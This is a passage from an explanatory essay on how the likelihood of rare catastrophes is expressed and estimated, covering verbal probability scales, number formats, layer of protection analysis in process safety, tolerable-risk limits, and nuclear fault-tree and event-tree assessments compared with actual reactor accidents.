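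The "per flight hour" is as important as the "one in a billion". Suppose a failure has that probability, and airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of the same type for 3,000 hours each a year over 25 years. The fleet flies 75 million hours in total, so the chance of at least one such failure is about 7%. A US intelligence analyst would call that "highly improbable", which sounds much like the regulators' phrase but describes a probability 70 million times as large. Both descriptions are correct, because the regulators' phrase refers to one flight hour and the analyst's to the whole life of the fleet.

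### When "highly unlikely" is also "High"

The same range of probabilities can get very different labels, even when the percentages are public. The UK Government officially described its 5–25% likelihood band as "highly unlikely" in the 2023 edition of the National Risk Register, and the *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) kept that phrase. The UK Government's guide to the 2026 edition puts a pandemic in the same band and labels it "High". Local officials also use this label. The matrix published by Staffordshire Prepared (2026) has five bands from "very low" to "very high", and labels 5–25% "High".

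Both labels are reasonable. An event with a 15% chance probably won't happen, so "highly unlikely" is a fair description. But the government says that everything on the register is relatively unlikely, and 15% is high compared with the other entries. The labels can mislead readers who see only the word. After the government published the 2026 edition, Infosecurity Magazine reported new cyberattack scenarios in the 5–25% band as "highly unlikely". Three weeks later, the Business Continuity Institute wrote in *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) that a pandemic had "a high likelihood of occurring". A manager who read both could easily conclude that the pandemic was several times likelier than the cyberattacks, but the register puts them in the same band.

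Officials also had to adapt the yardstick for the register. On the original scale, "highly unlikely" means about 10–20% and no term covers 7%, so they widened the phrase to 5–25%. The three lower bands, from 5% down to zero, all share the phrase "remote chance", so readers need the numbers to tell which of these bands a risk falls in.

Anyone writing ordinary prose will sometimes depart from the yardstick, and readers can't tell which uses of its words are official. The Record's *UK explains likelihood of catastrophic cyberattacks*, a report on the 2023 edition, quotes the register's description of one nuclear scenario as "extremely unlikely", a phrase the yardstick does not include. The same article describes the 5–25% band as "unlikely" in one paragraph and "highly unlikely" in another. The 2026 guide calls a total failure of the electricity grid "highly unlikely", although the government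 scored that risk at 1–5% in 2023, which would make it a "remote chance".

### How readers interpret the words

The IPCC defines its terms in its reports, but a 2012 international study by David Budescu and colleagues found that the public's understanding of them didn't necessarily match the definitions (cited in Schneider, Kerr and colleagues, 2023, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*). People interpreted the terms more accurately when the percentage range appeared beside the word every time than when it appeared only in a separate table.

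Budescu's team later repeated the work in 24 countries. Readers tended to interpret the IPCC's phrases as probabilities closer to 50% than the authors intended. As before, printing the ranges in the text reduced the error. When an event is rare, a reader who shifts its probability towards 50% overestimates the risk. The relative error can also be much larger than for common events. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60% when the author meant 80% is wrong by a quarter, while someone who takes "exceptionally unlikely" to mean 5% when the author meant 1 in a million is wrong by a factor of 50,000.

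A review by Schneider and colleagues cites an experiment in which people who saw only regulators' standard terms, such as "common" or "very rare", overestimated the risk of side effects from Covid-19 vaccines. Even specialists mix up the terms. The same review gives the IPCC's phrase for 99–100% as "almost certain", but the correct phrase is "virtually certain". On the British yardstick, "almost certain" starts at 95%.

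The severity of an event also affects how people interpret words for its likelihood. In three experiments published in 2011, Adam Harris and Adam Corner found that people assigned higher probabilities to a phrase such as "unlikely" when it described a severe outcome than when it described a more neutral one. This is a particular problem for catastrophes. Someone who compares risks by multiplying likelihood by severity will count severity twice if it has already raised their estimate of the likelihood.

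Kent noticed the opposite problem. The chart's term for a 30% chance is "probably not" or "improbable", but using it for an important event would sound more dismissive than the analyst intended. Kent specified that "unlikely" meant about a one-in-four chance that the event *would* happen. The two effects won't reliably cancel out, because one depends on the outcome and the other on whether the phrase draws attention to the event happening or not happening.

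Printing the numerical range beside the phrase would help and take almost no effort, but it wouldn't make the range narrower. "Remote chance (0–5%)" corrects a reader who thought the phrase meant 20%, but it doesn't show whether the author meant 1 in 50 or 1 in 50 million.

### The case for words

Kent called his opponents "poets", and some of their objections were good. One accused him of using artificial definitions to give language a "bogus precision". They also pointed out that many readers were poets too and would miss the exact meaning however carefully the analyst chose the word. Kent admitted this was true and said he deplored it.

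Numbers can also become separated from their warnings. Kent's office once had to produce tables showing how a foreign country might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The analysts knew the figures rested on assumptions, so they printed a warning in red across the tables in case the tables were separated from the text. A vague word doesn't need such a warning, because nobody would mistake it for a measurement.

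Convenience also matters. *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an article by a former US analyst in The Cipher Brief, argues that the official scale's seven categories are too many and proposes four broad ones instead. Only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments the analyst wrote or edited used the official scale. Analysts often give their views in a quick email or phone call, and the former analyst doubts that anyone can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points.

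This is reasonable advice for judging whether two countries will sign a peace deal. It would make things worse for rare catastrophes, because having fewer categories would probably make the lowest one even wider. The point about precision also doesn't apply to small probabilities, because the ratio between them is what matters. Someone who can't tell a 55% chance from a 60% chance may still have good reasons to think that one kind of reactor accident is 100 times rarer than another.

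Numbers don't have to be precise. An analyst who knows very little can write "somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000", which is vague but rules out both 1 in 20 and 1 in a billion, while "remote chance" could mean either. If the analyst can't defend even a wide range, it is more honest to write Kent's "possible" than "remote", because "remote" implies that somebody has judged the odds to be low. The strongest argument for numbers is what happened in 1951, when the board's vague phrase about an attack on Yugoslavia hid the fact that some members thought an attack likely and others did not.

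### Writing very small numbers

The usual formats for writing probabilities all have problems when the probability is very small. Percentages need decimals below 1%, and zeros are easy to miscount. For example, 1 in 100,000 is 0.001%, and one extra zero after the decimal point would make the risk look ten times smaller. A risk also tends to feel smaller when written as a percentage. Schneider and colleagues report that people generally see "a 5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20 people", although the two are equal.

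The "1 in X" format avoids decimals, but X gets bigger as the risk gets smaller. Some people comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 conclude that the second risk is greater because 700 is the larger number. Someone who made the same mistake with 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million would think the second risk was greater, when it is a thousand times smaller.

A fixed denominator prevents this. Per 10 million, those two risks become 1,000 and 1. But the size of the numbers affects how people feel about the risks. Schneider and colleagues cite research in which people saw 10 in 200 as riskier than 1 in 20. In 2011, Stefania Pighin and colleagues found the opposite for medical risks, with people judging a "1 in X" risk to be larger than the same risk written with a bigger numerator. These findings don't show which format is neutral, but a fixed denominator at least makes it clear which risk is larger.

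Schneider and colleagues recommend giving the same figure in more than one format, and stating both the chance that the event will happen and the chance that it won't. They also warn against giving a relative change without the original risk. This matters a great deal for small probabilities, since a safeguard that "halves the risk" prevents one disaster in 200 cases if the original risk was 1 in 100, but one in two million if it was 1 in a million.

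Most of this research concerns medicine, where "5 in a million" means five patients out of a million. A catastrophe that could happen only once has no such group to count. A writer can say "1 in a million per year", but readers can't picture a million comparable years, and asking them to imagine a million copies of the world may not make the number easier to understand.

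## Order-of-magnitude scales and protection layers in process safety

An explosion at a refinery or chemical plant could kill everyone on site and many people who live nearby, and most plants have never had one. Their engineers still have to estimate how often one would happen, because the estimate determines which safeguards they install. Many of their decisions depend on the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, so they work in powers of ten. They calculate the frequency of an accident that has never happened from how often smaller failures have occurred.

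### Bands one factor of ten wide

A large plant has hundreds or thousands of hazards, so assessors often round each one's yearly probability to within a factor of ten. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor who goes on to rate AI on the same scale, illustrates this with real hazards and invented probabilities:

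- a valve that scalds a worker with steam: 1 in 10 a year
- an ageing tower that collapses and kills bystanders: 1 in 100
- a heat exchanger that explodes and maims someone: 1 in 1,000
- a leak of toxic gas that poisons an operator: 1 in 10,000

These bands are wider than the fivefold bands in the UK's National Risk Register, but they continue downwards instead of ending in a catch-all category. For example, *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) plots tolerable accident frequencies on a scale from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million a year.

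Assessors need the lower end of the scale for scenarios that could kill tens, hundreds or thousands of people. According to MIRI's essay, well-run US oil and gas companies routinely accept, at most, very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of one death from a single source. They would not accept the same chance of poisoning a nearby city. For such scenarios, assessors do much longer studies, specify several redundant safeguards, and plot the results on a matrix extended to include worse consequences.

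Assessors also distinguish a hazard's *inherent risk*, which is the risk without any safeguards, from its *residual risk*, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are counted. Suppose two hazards both have a residual frequency of 1 in a million a year, but the first has an inherent frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year and the second 1 in 10. The safeguards have to reduce the frequency only tenfold for the first hazard, but by a factor of 100,000 for the second. If assessors have overrated the second hazard's safeguards, its true risk could be far higher than the residual figure.

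### Layer of protection analysis

The usual way to calculate a residual frequency is *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA). Several chemical companies developed it in the 1990s, and a 2001 textbook made it widely known. Two of the textbook's main authors have since reviewed how the industry uses LOPA. Their review, *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), estimates that engineers have probably carried out several million of these analyses.

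An analyst starts with one cause and one consequence. For example, a vessel's pressure controller fails, and the pressure rises until the vessel bursts and kills ten people. The analyst estimates the *initiating frequency*, which is how often the controller fails, and lists the *protection layers*, each of which must be able to stop the accident on its own. Each layer has a *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it doesn't work when needed. Multiplying the initiating frequency by all of these probabilities gives the frequency of the accident.

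| Step | Value | Frequency of the accident so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure controller fails | 0.1 a year | 1 in 10 a year |
| Operator fails to respond to an alarm | 0.1 | 1 in 100 a year |
| Automatic shutdown fails | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Relief valve fails to open | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |

The first value is a frequency, and the others are probabilities. Multiplying two frequencies would give a result "per year squared", which is meaningless. When the values are round powers of ten, people can multiply them by adding up the zeros: 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6. Bridges and colleagues have seen companies buy software for this, which they compare to using a sledgehammer to crack a nut.

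The analyst then compares the result with a target. For an accident that would kill ten people, Stanley and colleagues propose a maximum of 1 in 100,000 a year at an existing plant and 1 in a million at a new one. The vessel meets both targets, with no margin on the stricter one.

If the vessel had no automatic shutdown, the accident's frequency would be 1 in 10,000 a year. To meet the target for a new plant, the engineers would need a shutdown system that fails no more than once in 100 demands. They specify such systems by *safety integrity level* (SIL). The International Electrotechnical Commission defines these levels in two standards, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for the process industries. For systems that rarely have to act, each level covers a tenfold range of probabilities of failure on demand.

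| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in accident frequency |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The width of the bands matters more when several systems must all fail for an accident to happen. Two independent SIL 2 systems could both fail as often as once in 10,000 demands or as rarely as once in a million, a hundredfold range, so an analyst needs each system's actual failure probability as well as its level.

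### When layers fail together

Multiplying the probabilities is only correct if the layers fail independently. In the example, suppose that 10% of the failures in the shutdown system and the relief valve have a common cause that disables both, such as a sticky product that clogs the pressure sensor and the valve inlet. Each layer still fails once in 100 demands. But 0.001 of that 0.01 is now the common cause, and the remaining 0.009 is independent. The chance that both fail is therefore

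0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.001081

instead of 0.0001. The accident's frequency rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 93,000 a year, which is about eleven times higher. It now misses the target for a new plant by a wide margin and the target for an existing plant by a narrow one, although no individual layer has become less reliable.

Even if only 1% of the failures have a common cause, the result roughly doubles. Common causes also limit how much another layer reduces the risk. If the engineers add a third layer with the same failure probability of 0.01, and the sticky product clogs that one too, the frequency only falls to about 1 in 100,000. Ordinary LOPA arithmetic would give 1 in 100 million, which is a thousand times lower.

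Failures can be linked in less obvious ways than through a shared pipe. Bridges and colleagues give the example of a water pipe in Houston with electric heating to stop it freezing. If the power fails once a year and freezing weather lasts for about one week a year, multiplying the two gives a frozen pipe about once in 50 years. But freezing weather causes power cuts, so the true figure could be closer to once a year. Analysts also often multiply by the chance that anyone is nearby when the accident happens, though people tend to gather when something goes wrong. In at least one accident, two shifts of operators, mechanics, foremen and engineers were present because they were trying to fix the problem.

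LOPA therefore has strict rules about what counts as a layer and how much credit the analyst can give it:

- A layer can't share equipment with the initiating failure or with another layer. If the pressure gauge that misled the controller also triggers the alarm, the alarm doesn't count.
- The analyst can count any one work group, such as an operating shift, only once per scenario. A second operator on the same shift probably has the same training and the same wrong idea about what is happening.
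- Under IEC 61511, an ordinary control system can earn credit for reducing the risk by less than a factor of ten, according to HSL (2016), the laboratory of Britain's workplace safety regulator. Nor can an analyst assume, when its failure starts the accident, that it fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years.
- Splitting one system into two does not make it count twice. Two sensors and two valves that share a computer are one system. If the computer fails once in 1,000 demands, the whole system can't do better than that, however good the sensors and valves are.

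If the layers are not independent, the analyst has to use a fault tree or an event tree, which can represent shared causes explicitly.

Analysts don't always follow these rules. In 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot in England, and the resulting explosions and fire engulfed 20 large tanks. Afterwards, other fuel depots sent LOPA studies of tank overfilling to the regulator. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of them. Many did not show that their layers were independent, and often the same level gauge or computer seemed to be part of more than one layer. One study listed failure of the tank gauge as a cause of overfilling, then counted the gauge's alarm as protection against it.

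### Hidden failures

MIRI's essay uses car tyres to explain the difference between *evident* and *hidden* failures. A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but may not notice a flat spare until they need it. Most protection layers can fail in a hidden way because they do nothing in normal operation. A valve that should cut off the fuel to a furnace can stick open for years without anyone knowing, until the furnace malfunctions.

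The probability of failure on demand therefore depends on how often somebody tests the layer as well as on how often it breaks. If it breaks at a rate of λ per year and engineers test it every *T* years, then, as long as λ × *T* is small,

probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T / 2

The formula divides by 2 because a failure at a random time goes unnoticed, on average, for half the interval between tests. For example, a valve that fails once in 50 years and is tested every year will be out of action about 1% of the time. Testing it only every five years raises that to about 5%.

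Suppose the shutdown system and the relief valve in the pressure vessel each break once in 50 years, and a budget cut reduces testing from every year to every five years. The chance that both are broken when needed rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 400, so the accident becomes 25 times as frequent. The two layers may have no parts in common, but both depend on the same maintenance department.

The formula also shows when simple multiplication overestimates a risk. If a layer with annual tests and a failure probability of 0.01 has to act ten times a year, multiplication gives 0.1 accidents a year. But a layer with those figures breaks only 0.02 times a year, so it can't let through accidents more often than that. Frequent use reveals a failure quickly, as a test would, but through an accident.

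People cause hidden failures too. Many plants have isolation valves next to their relief valves so that maintenance crews can remove the relief valves. If someone leaves an isolation valve closed, the relief valve can't relieve the pressure. Bridges and colleagues report data from several companies in which relief valves themselves failed in 0.1% to 2% of demands, while the isolation valves were wrongly closed about 1% to 4% of the time, despite being tagged as sealed open. The committee for an industry handbook decided that analysts should assign a relief valve with an isolation valve a failure probability of 0.1 until the plant can prove a lower one. In the worked example, that change alone would raise the estimated frequency of a burst vessel tenfold.

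Bridges and colleagues think the official SIL calculations cover the instruments but leave out human errors, such as forgetting to take a system out of bypass mode or miscalibrating several sensors in the same way. They argue that a system rated SIL 3 may perform only at SIL 1.

### How much risk is tolerable

A calculated frequency is only useful if somebody has decided what frequency is too high. In Britain, the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The current version, in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), divides risks into three regions: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable.

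| Boundary | Yearly limit |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable for a worker | above 1 in 1,000 chance of death |
| Unacceptable for a member of the public | above 1 in 10,000 chance of death |
| Broadly acceptable for either | below 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death |
| Intolerable for a major industrial site | accident killing 50 or more people, above 1 in 5,000 |

The limits on individual risk rarely matter, because the risk in most industries is far below them. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers and 1 in 390,000 service workers died at work. Some activities have much looser limits. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a space mission, according to MIRI's essay.

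In the middle region, companies must reduce risks until they are *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). A company has to adopt a further safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. For sites with major accident hazards, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (since withdrawn) valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It also mentioned a suggestion that companies should spend up to ten times the benefit when a risk is close to the unacceptable region.

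Suppose a safeguard lasting 30 years would cut the frequency of an accident that kills ten people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 a year. It would prevent 0.027 deaths on average, worth about £45,000, so at the maximum ratio the company should be willing to spend about £450,000. If the safeguard cuts the frequency by 90% whatever the starting value, a tenfold error in the original frequency causes a tenfold error in the budget. An original frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year would justify spending about £4.5 million.

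For accidents with many deaths, engineers draw an *F–N curve*, which shows on logarithmic axes how often they expect an accident that kills *N* or more people. HSE originally set a limit at only one point, 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people. Its later guidance extended this into a line with a slope of −1, so the limit is ten times lower for ten times as many deaths. It is 1 in 1,000 a year for ten or more deaths and 1 in 50,000 for 500 or more. This slope gives no extra weight to large disasters. At a site whose curve lies exactly on the line, accidents that kill 10 to 100 people would cause as many deaths in the long run as accidents that kill 100 to 1,000.

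HSE derived the 50-death limit from the petrochemical plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers had judged the risk from these plants to be just tolerable after improvements. The limit therefore reflects a political judgement about one place, and HSE warned that it might not be valid for very different hazards, such as a burst dam. It also applies to each site separately, so a country with 1,000 sites at the limit could expect such an accident once every five years.

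Analysts often compare their results with the wrong limit. HSE's limits for an individual cover all the hazards that person faces, whereas a LOPA calculation usually covers one scenario. Stanley and colleagues therefore divide the target by ten, assuming that a site has about ten comparable scenarios. The same problem can arise within one scenario. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) considers accidents with several possible causes. If five causes each produce the accident at exactly the target frequency, it happens five times as often as the target allows, even though each separate calculation meets the target.

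### How reliable the results are

HSL lists several sources for the input numbers: records from the same site, records from a similar process elsewhere, a formal method of estimating human error, and generic published figures. A plant's own records are the most relevant, but one plant may not have run long enough for its records to show the rate of a failure that happens once in 50 years. Generic figures draw on more experience, but possibly from very different conditions. For instance, a relief valve in clean gas fails much less often than one in acid.

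Staff could learn more from near misses, such as when only the last protection layer prevented an accident. Bridges and colleagues think plants should report 20 to 100 near misses for every accident, but estimate that the industry reports about two.

In the 15 fuel depot studies, the most common fault was copying figures from tables in IEC 61511 without showing that they suited the site. Nine of the studies give a protection layer a failure probability of exactly 0.19, which sites with different equipment and staff are unlikely to have all reached by measurement. If two things each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 0.19 (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), and 10% was the usual unsupported figure for both the tank gauge and the operator's response.

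The studies' final results ranged from about 2 in 100 million to about 2 in 1,000 a year, a factor of around 100,000. The sites differed, so some of this range is real, and the figures don't show how much analysts would disagree about a single plant. But all the sites stored flammable liquids in tanks, and it is hard to believe that one was 100,000 times safer than another. Much of the variation came from the initiating events, whose combined frequency ranged from about once in 4,000 years to 12 times a year. Chambers and colleagues noticed that several studies had broken the initiating event into steps and multiplied their probabilities as if the steps were independent, which can produce a very low number. Only one study tested how much its conclusion depended on its assumptions, and it varied only one of them.

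Stanley and colleagues report that targets vary too, sometimes by orders of magnitude between similar sites with similar hazards. They have also found studies in which several mistakes happened to cancel out, so the recommended protection was about right.

Bridges and colleagues estimate that each input is usually uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. They write the result of a typical calculation as 10^(−6±1), meaning between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. That range seems too narrow. If all four inputs in the pressure vessel example are uncertain by a factor of ten and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel, but the result is still uncertain by a factor of about 100. Bridges and colleagues also point out that the errors are likely to be in the same direction, because the same managers are responsible for all the maintenance. If all four inputs were ten times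 too optimistic, the true frequency would be 10,000 times higher, or once in 100 years.

They call any calculated frequency below 1 in 10,000 a year "meaningless", because mistakes by the same operators and maintenance staff would probably outweigh everything else. They also argue that nuclear engineers predicted one meltdown per million reactor-years, but five to eight have happened in about 9,000, roughly a thousand times the predicted rate. This is weak evidence, since they cite no source for the prediction and say that three of the meltdowns were never made public. The argument about shared staff is stronger, because it follows from the same arithmetic as the common-cause example.

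If they are right, the method cannot reliably show that the strictest targets have been met, because those are around 1 in a million a year, a hundred times lower than the lowest result they trust. Rates this low can be measured in a large population. HSE could calculate that gas accidents killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year in the late 1990s because it was counting deaths among tens of millions of people. Nobody can check a figure for one type of vessel this way, since at a rate of 1 in a million a year, even 1,000 identical vessels would have to run for 1,000 years to produce one accident on average.

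Analysts can also accurately estimate the frequency of the wrong accident. Before Buncefield, most would have expected spilled petrol to collect around the tank and cause a serious fire there, but not a catastrophe. Few would have predicted the massive explosions, because people thought petrol vapour in the open did not easily explode. Better data on gauges and valves would not have corrected that mistake, and analysts would have thought the safeguards that now seem necessary were excessive.

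### Hazards with no failure data

LOPA can estimate the frequency of an accident that has never happened because the component failures that would lead to it have happened before and been recorded. For example, an analyst can use records of how often relief valves stick to estimate how often a vessel would burst, even if no such vessel ever has. If there are no records of the component failures either, every number the analyst multiplies would be a guess. Multiplying four guesses can easily give 1 in a million, and writing the result as a power of ten doesn't make it any better founded.

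Bridges and colleagues advise engineers to trust comparisons between safeguards rather than the numbers themselves. This is sensible when the options differ in only one respect. If two designs are identical except that one has an extra, separate shutdown system, errors in the other inputs affect both equally, and the comparison depends only on how well the extra system works. Comparisons are much less reliable when nobody knows which causes of failure the layers share. In the earlier example, the third layer appeared to reduce the risk a hundredfold but actually reduced it by less than 10%.

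Other parts of the method need no failure data. Engineers can list every safeguard against a new hazard and check whether one event, one faulty component or one mistaken group of people could defeat several of them. They can identify safeguards that might fail unnoticed and test those regularly. They can also report the inherent risk separately from the residual risk, so managers can see how much of the claimed safety depends on safeguards that have never had to work in an emergency.

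Repeated tests can also replace some of the guesses with measurements. If a safeguard works in 1,000 realistic and independent tests, engineers have good evidence that it fails less than about once in 300 demands, whether or not the accident has ever happened. Making the tests realistic is difficult. A workbench test can show that a relief valve opens, but it can't detect a closed isolation valve that would block it in the plant.

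## Building a probability from parts, and allowing for a flawed analysis

Layer of protection analysis follows one chain of failures from one cause to one accident. A nuclear reactor has thousands of these chains, and many involve the same pumps, cables and operators. To estimate the chance that any of them will melt the core, engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment*, which maps the chains as branching diagrams and adds up their probabilities. The first detailed assessment of this kind was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

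Engineers can now compare such estimates with decades of experience from reactors and the Space Shuttle. Accidents have often been several times more frequent than calculated, largely because of failures missing from the diagrams. Nobody can make this comparison for a catastrophe that has never happened, so analysts need another way to allow for mistakes in the analysis.

### Event trees and fault trees

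An *event tree* starts with one failure and works forwards in time. At each safeguard it splits into two branches, one where the safeguard works and one where it doesn't. A *fault tree* works backwards from an unwanted event, such as a loss of backup power, to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Engineers use fault trees to calculate the probabilities for the event tree's branches.

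Suppose a reactor loses power from the grid once every ten years and needs electricity to pump its cooling water. Two diesel generators provide backup power, and they share a fuel tank. The fault tree for backup power has two junctions, called gates:

- At an AND gate, every input has to fail. Each generator fails to start in 2% of attempts, so the chance that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.
- At an OR gate, one failure is enough. Backup power fails if both generators fail or if the shared tank contains bad fuel, which has a probability of 0.0006. The total is about 0.001.

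The event tree then covers what happens after the grid fails. Suppose that, without backup power, engineers have an 80% chance of restoring electricity before the core melts, and that the containment building has a 90% chance of holding if the core melts.

| Outcome | Calculation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Backup power works | 0.1 × 0.999 | about 1 in 10 a year |
| Backup fails, engineers restore power in time | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.8 | 1 in 12,500 a year |
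| Core melts, containment holds | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 1 in 56,000 a year |
| Core melts, containment fails | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 1 in 500,000 a year |

Adding the last two rows gives a core melt frequency of 1 in 50,000 a year from this one cause. In a full assessment, engineers repeat the calculation for burst pipes, stuck valves and every other starting event they can think of, then add the frequencies.

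The fault tree includes the shared tank only because somebody thought of it. If the engineers had forgotten it, they would have calculated a core melt frequency of 1 in 125,000, and nothing in the diagram would have looked wrong. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, point out that no tree can be complete in a mathematical sense. An analyst can at most give good reasons to think that whatever is missing contributes little. The group also notes that the branches suit components that either work or fail, whereas valves can also leak and fires vary in size.

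Trees also need parts with known failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is a problem for AI because nobody can break a neural network down into such parts.

### Means, medians and uncertain inputs

The inputs to a tree are uncertain, so analysts usually give each one a range. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The output is a distribution of possible frequencies instead of a single number.

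Suppose the engineers in the example are 90% sure that their figures for grid failures and repairs are each right to within a factor of 3, and 90% sure that their figure for backup power is right to within a factor of 10. Suppose also that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale (a *lognormal* distribution). The median core melt frequency is still 1 in 50,000 a year, but the 90% range runs from about 1 in 800,000 to 1 in 3,100. The mean is about 1 in 12,000, four times the median, because the few very high values raise the average far more than the very low ones reduce it.

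The mean is the right figure to use for the expected number of accidents. The *Reactor Safety Study* gave medians, and according to Lewis and colleagues, some readers mistook them for means and so underestimated the predicted risk. The gap between the mean and the median grows quickly with the uncertainty. If all four inputs in the pressure vessel example from the previous section were uncertain by a factor of ten, the mean would be about 50 times the median.

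The choice of average can matter even more when analysts disagree about how a system fails. The study estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut the reactor down, would all fail. If the rods fail independently, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance is one in a trillion. If one in every 100 failures disables all three rods, it is one in a million. The study multiplied the two figures and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. An ordinary average gives one in two million, 500 times higher.

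Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They accepted averaging several models in principle, as long as each is weighted by the probability that it is right. But even an analyst who was 90% sure that the rods fail independently would get one in ten million, 100 times the study's figure, because the pessimistic model determines the average unless the analyst is almost certain that it is wrong.

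### Predicted and actual reactor accidents

The *Reactor Safety Study*, directed by the MIT nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The team put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, give or take a factor of five. For the 100 reactors that the US expected to have by 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. They put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people among the 100 reactors at 1 in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite hitting a populated area. They thought it unlikely that they had missed an accident that would significantly change the total.

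The commission later asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. The panel supported the method and wanted regulators to use it more. It could not tell whether the core melt figure was too high or too low, but it concluded that the margin of error was too narrow. Many failure rates rested on very little data, and the team had studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. The team had also struggled to quantify failures with a common cause. But it had not allowed for operators improvising during an accident, which may have made its estimate too high. The commission then announced that it did not consider the study's overall risk figures reliable.

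Science Applications, Inc. defended the study in a reply to the panel, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, but also found the study's error bars too small by a factor of 13. The reply concluded that the study had most likely overestimated the risk by a factor of 12.

The core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, about six months after the panel reported. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) counts that accident, Chernobyl and Fukushima as three core melts in about 15,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) counts eight, because it includes smaller meltdowns at commercial reactors and counts the three damaged reactors at Fukushima separately. The nuclear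 industry's World Nuclear Association, in *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, counts three significant accidents in what is now more than 20,000 reactor-years.

| Count | Observed rate per reactor-year | Compared with the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World Nuclear Association, 3 accidents | about 1 in 6,700 | 3 times higher |
| Benjamin and colleagues, 3 accidents | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times higher |
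| Raju, counting Fukushima once | 1 in 2,541 | 8 times higher |
| Raju, counting Fukushima as three | 1 in 1,906 | 10 times higher |

If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 4%, so the central estimate was probably too low. The top of the study's range was 1 in 4,000, which is consistent with three accidents. The comparison is rough because the study covered only the two types of reactor then in use in the US, and Chernobyl was a different Soviet design.

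The causes of the accidents are more informative than the totals. Benjamin and colleagues note that Three Mile Island became a core melt mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a problem the 1975 study had not considered. At Chernobyl, the operators took actions the risk analyses of the time did not cover. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a known type of risk, which makes the rate from known risks about 1 in 15,000, close to the prediction. One accident can't confirm a rate, but the pattern suggests the arithmetic was roughly right for the accidents in the trees, and that accidents missing from the trees explain why the observed rate was higher than predicted.

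Raju goes further and argues that the record rules out the much lower figures that manufacturers have calculated for three newer designs, which range from 1 to 7 in 10 million per reactor-year. If all the world's reactors had been that safe, even one core melt by 2012 would have been very unlikely. Raju reaches a similar result after allowing for large improvements in safety over time. The record is strong evidence against such figures for the reactors that existed, but weaker evidence about the new designs, none of which was among the reactors that melted.

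Raju also shows how easily a calculation can produce a tiny probability. Fukushima had 13 backup generators, and the tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance that exactly 12 would fail in the same year was about one in 100 billion.

Some early estimates were even cruder. In 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure of its reactors at one in a million a year, because it expected each of three major subsystems to fail only once in 100 years. This calculation wrongly multiplies three frequencies. Bridges and colleagues may have had this kind of prediction in mind when they wrote that meltdowns were a thousand times more common than engineers had expected. The best-known official estimate was wrong by a factor of three to ten.

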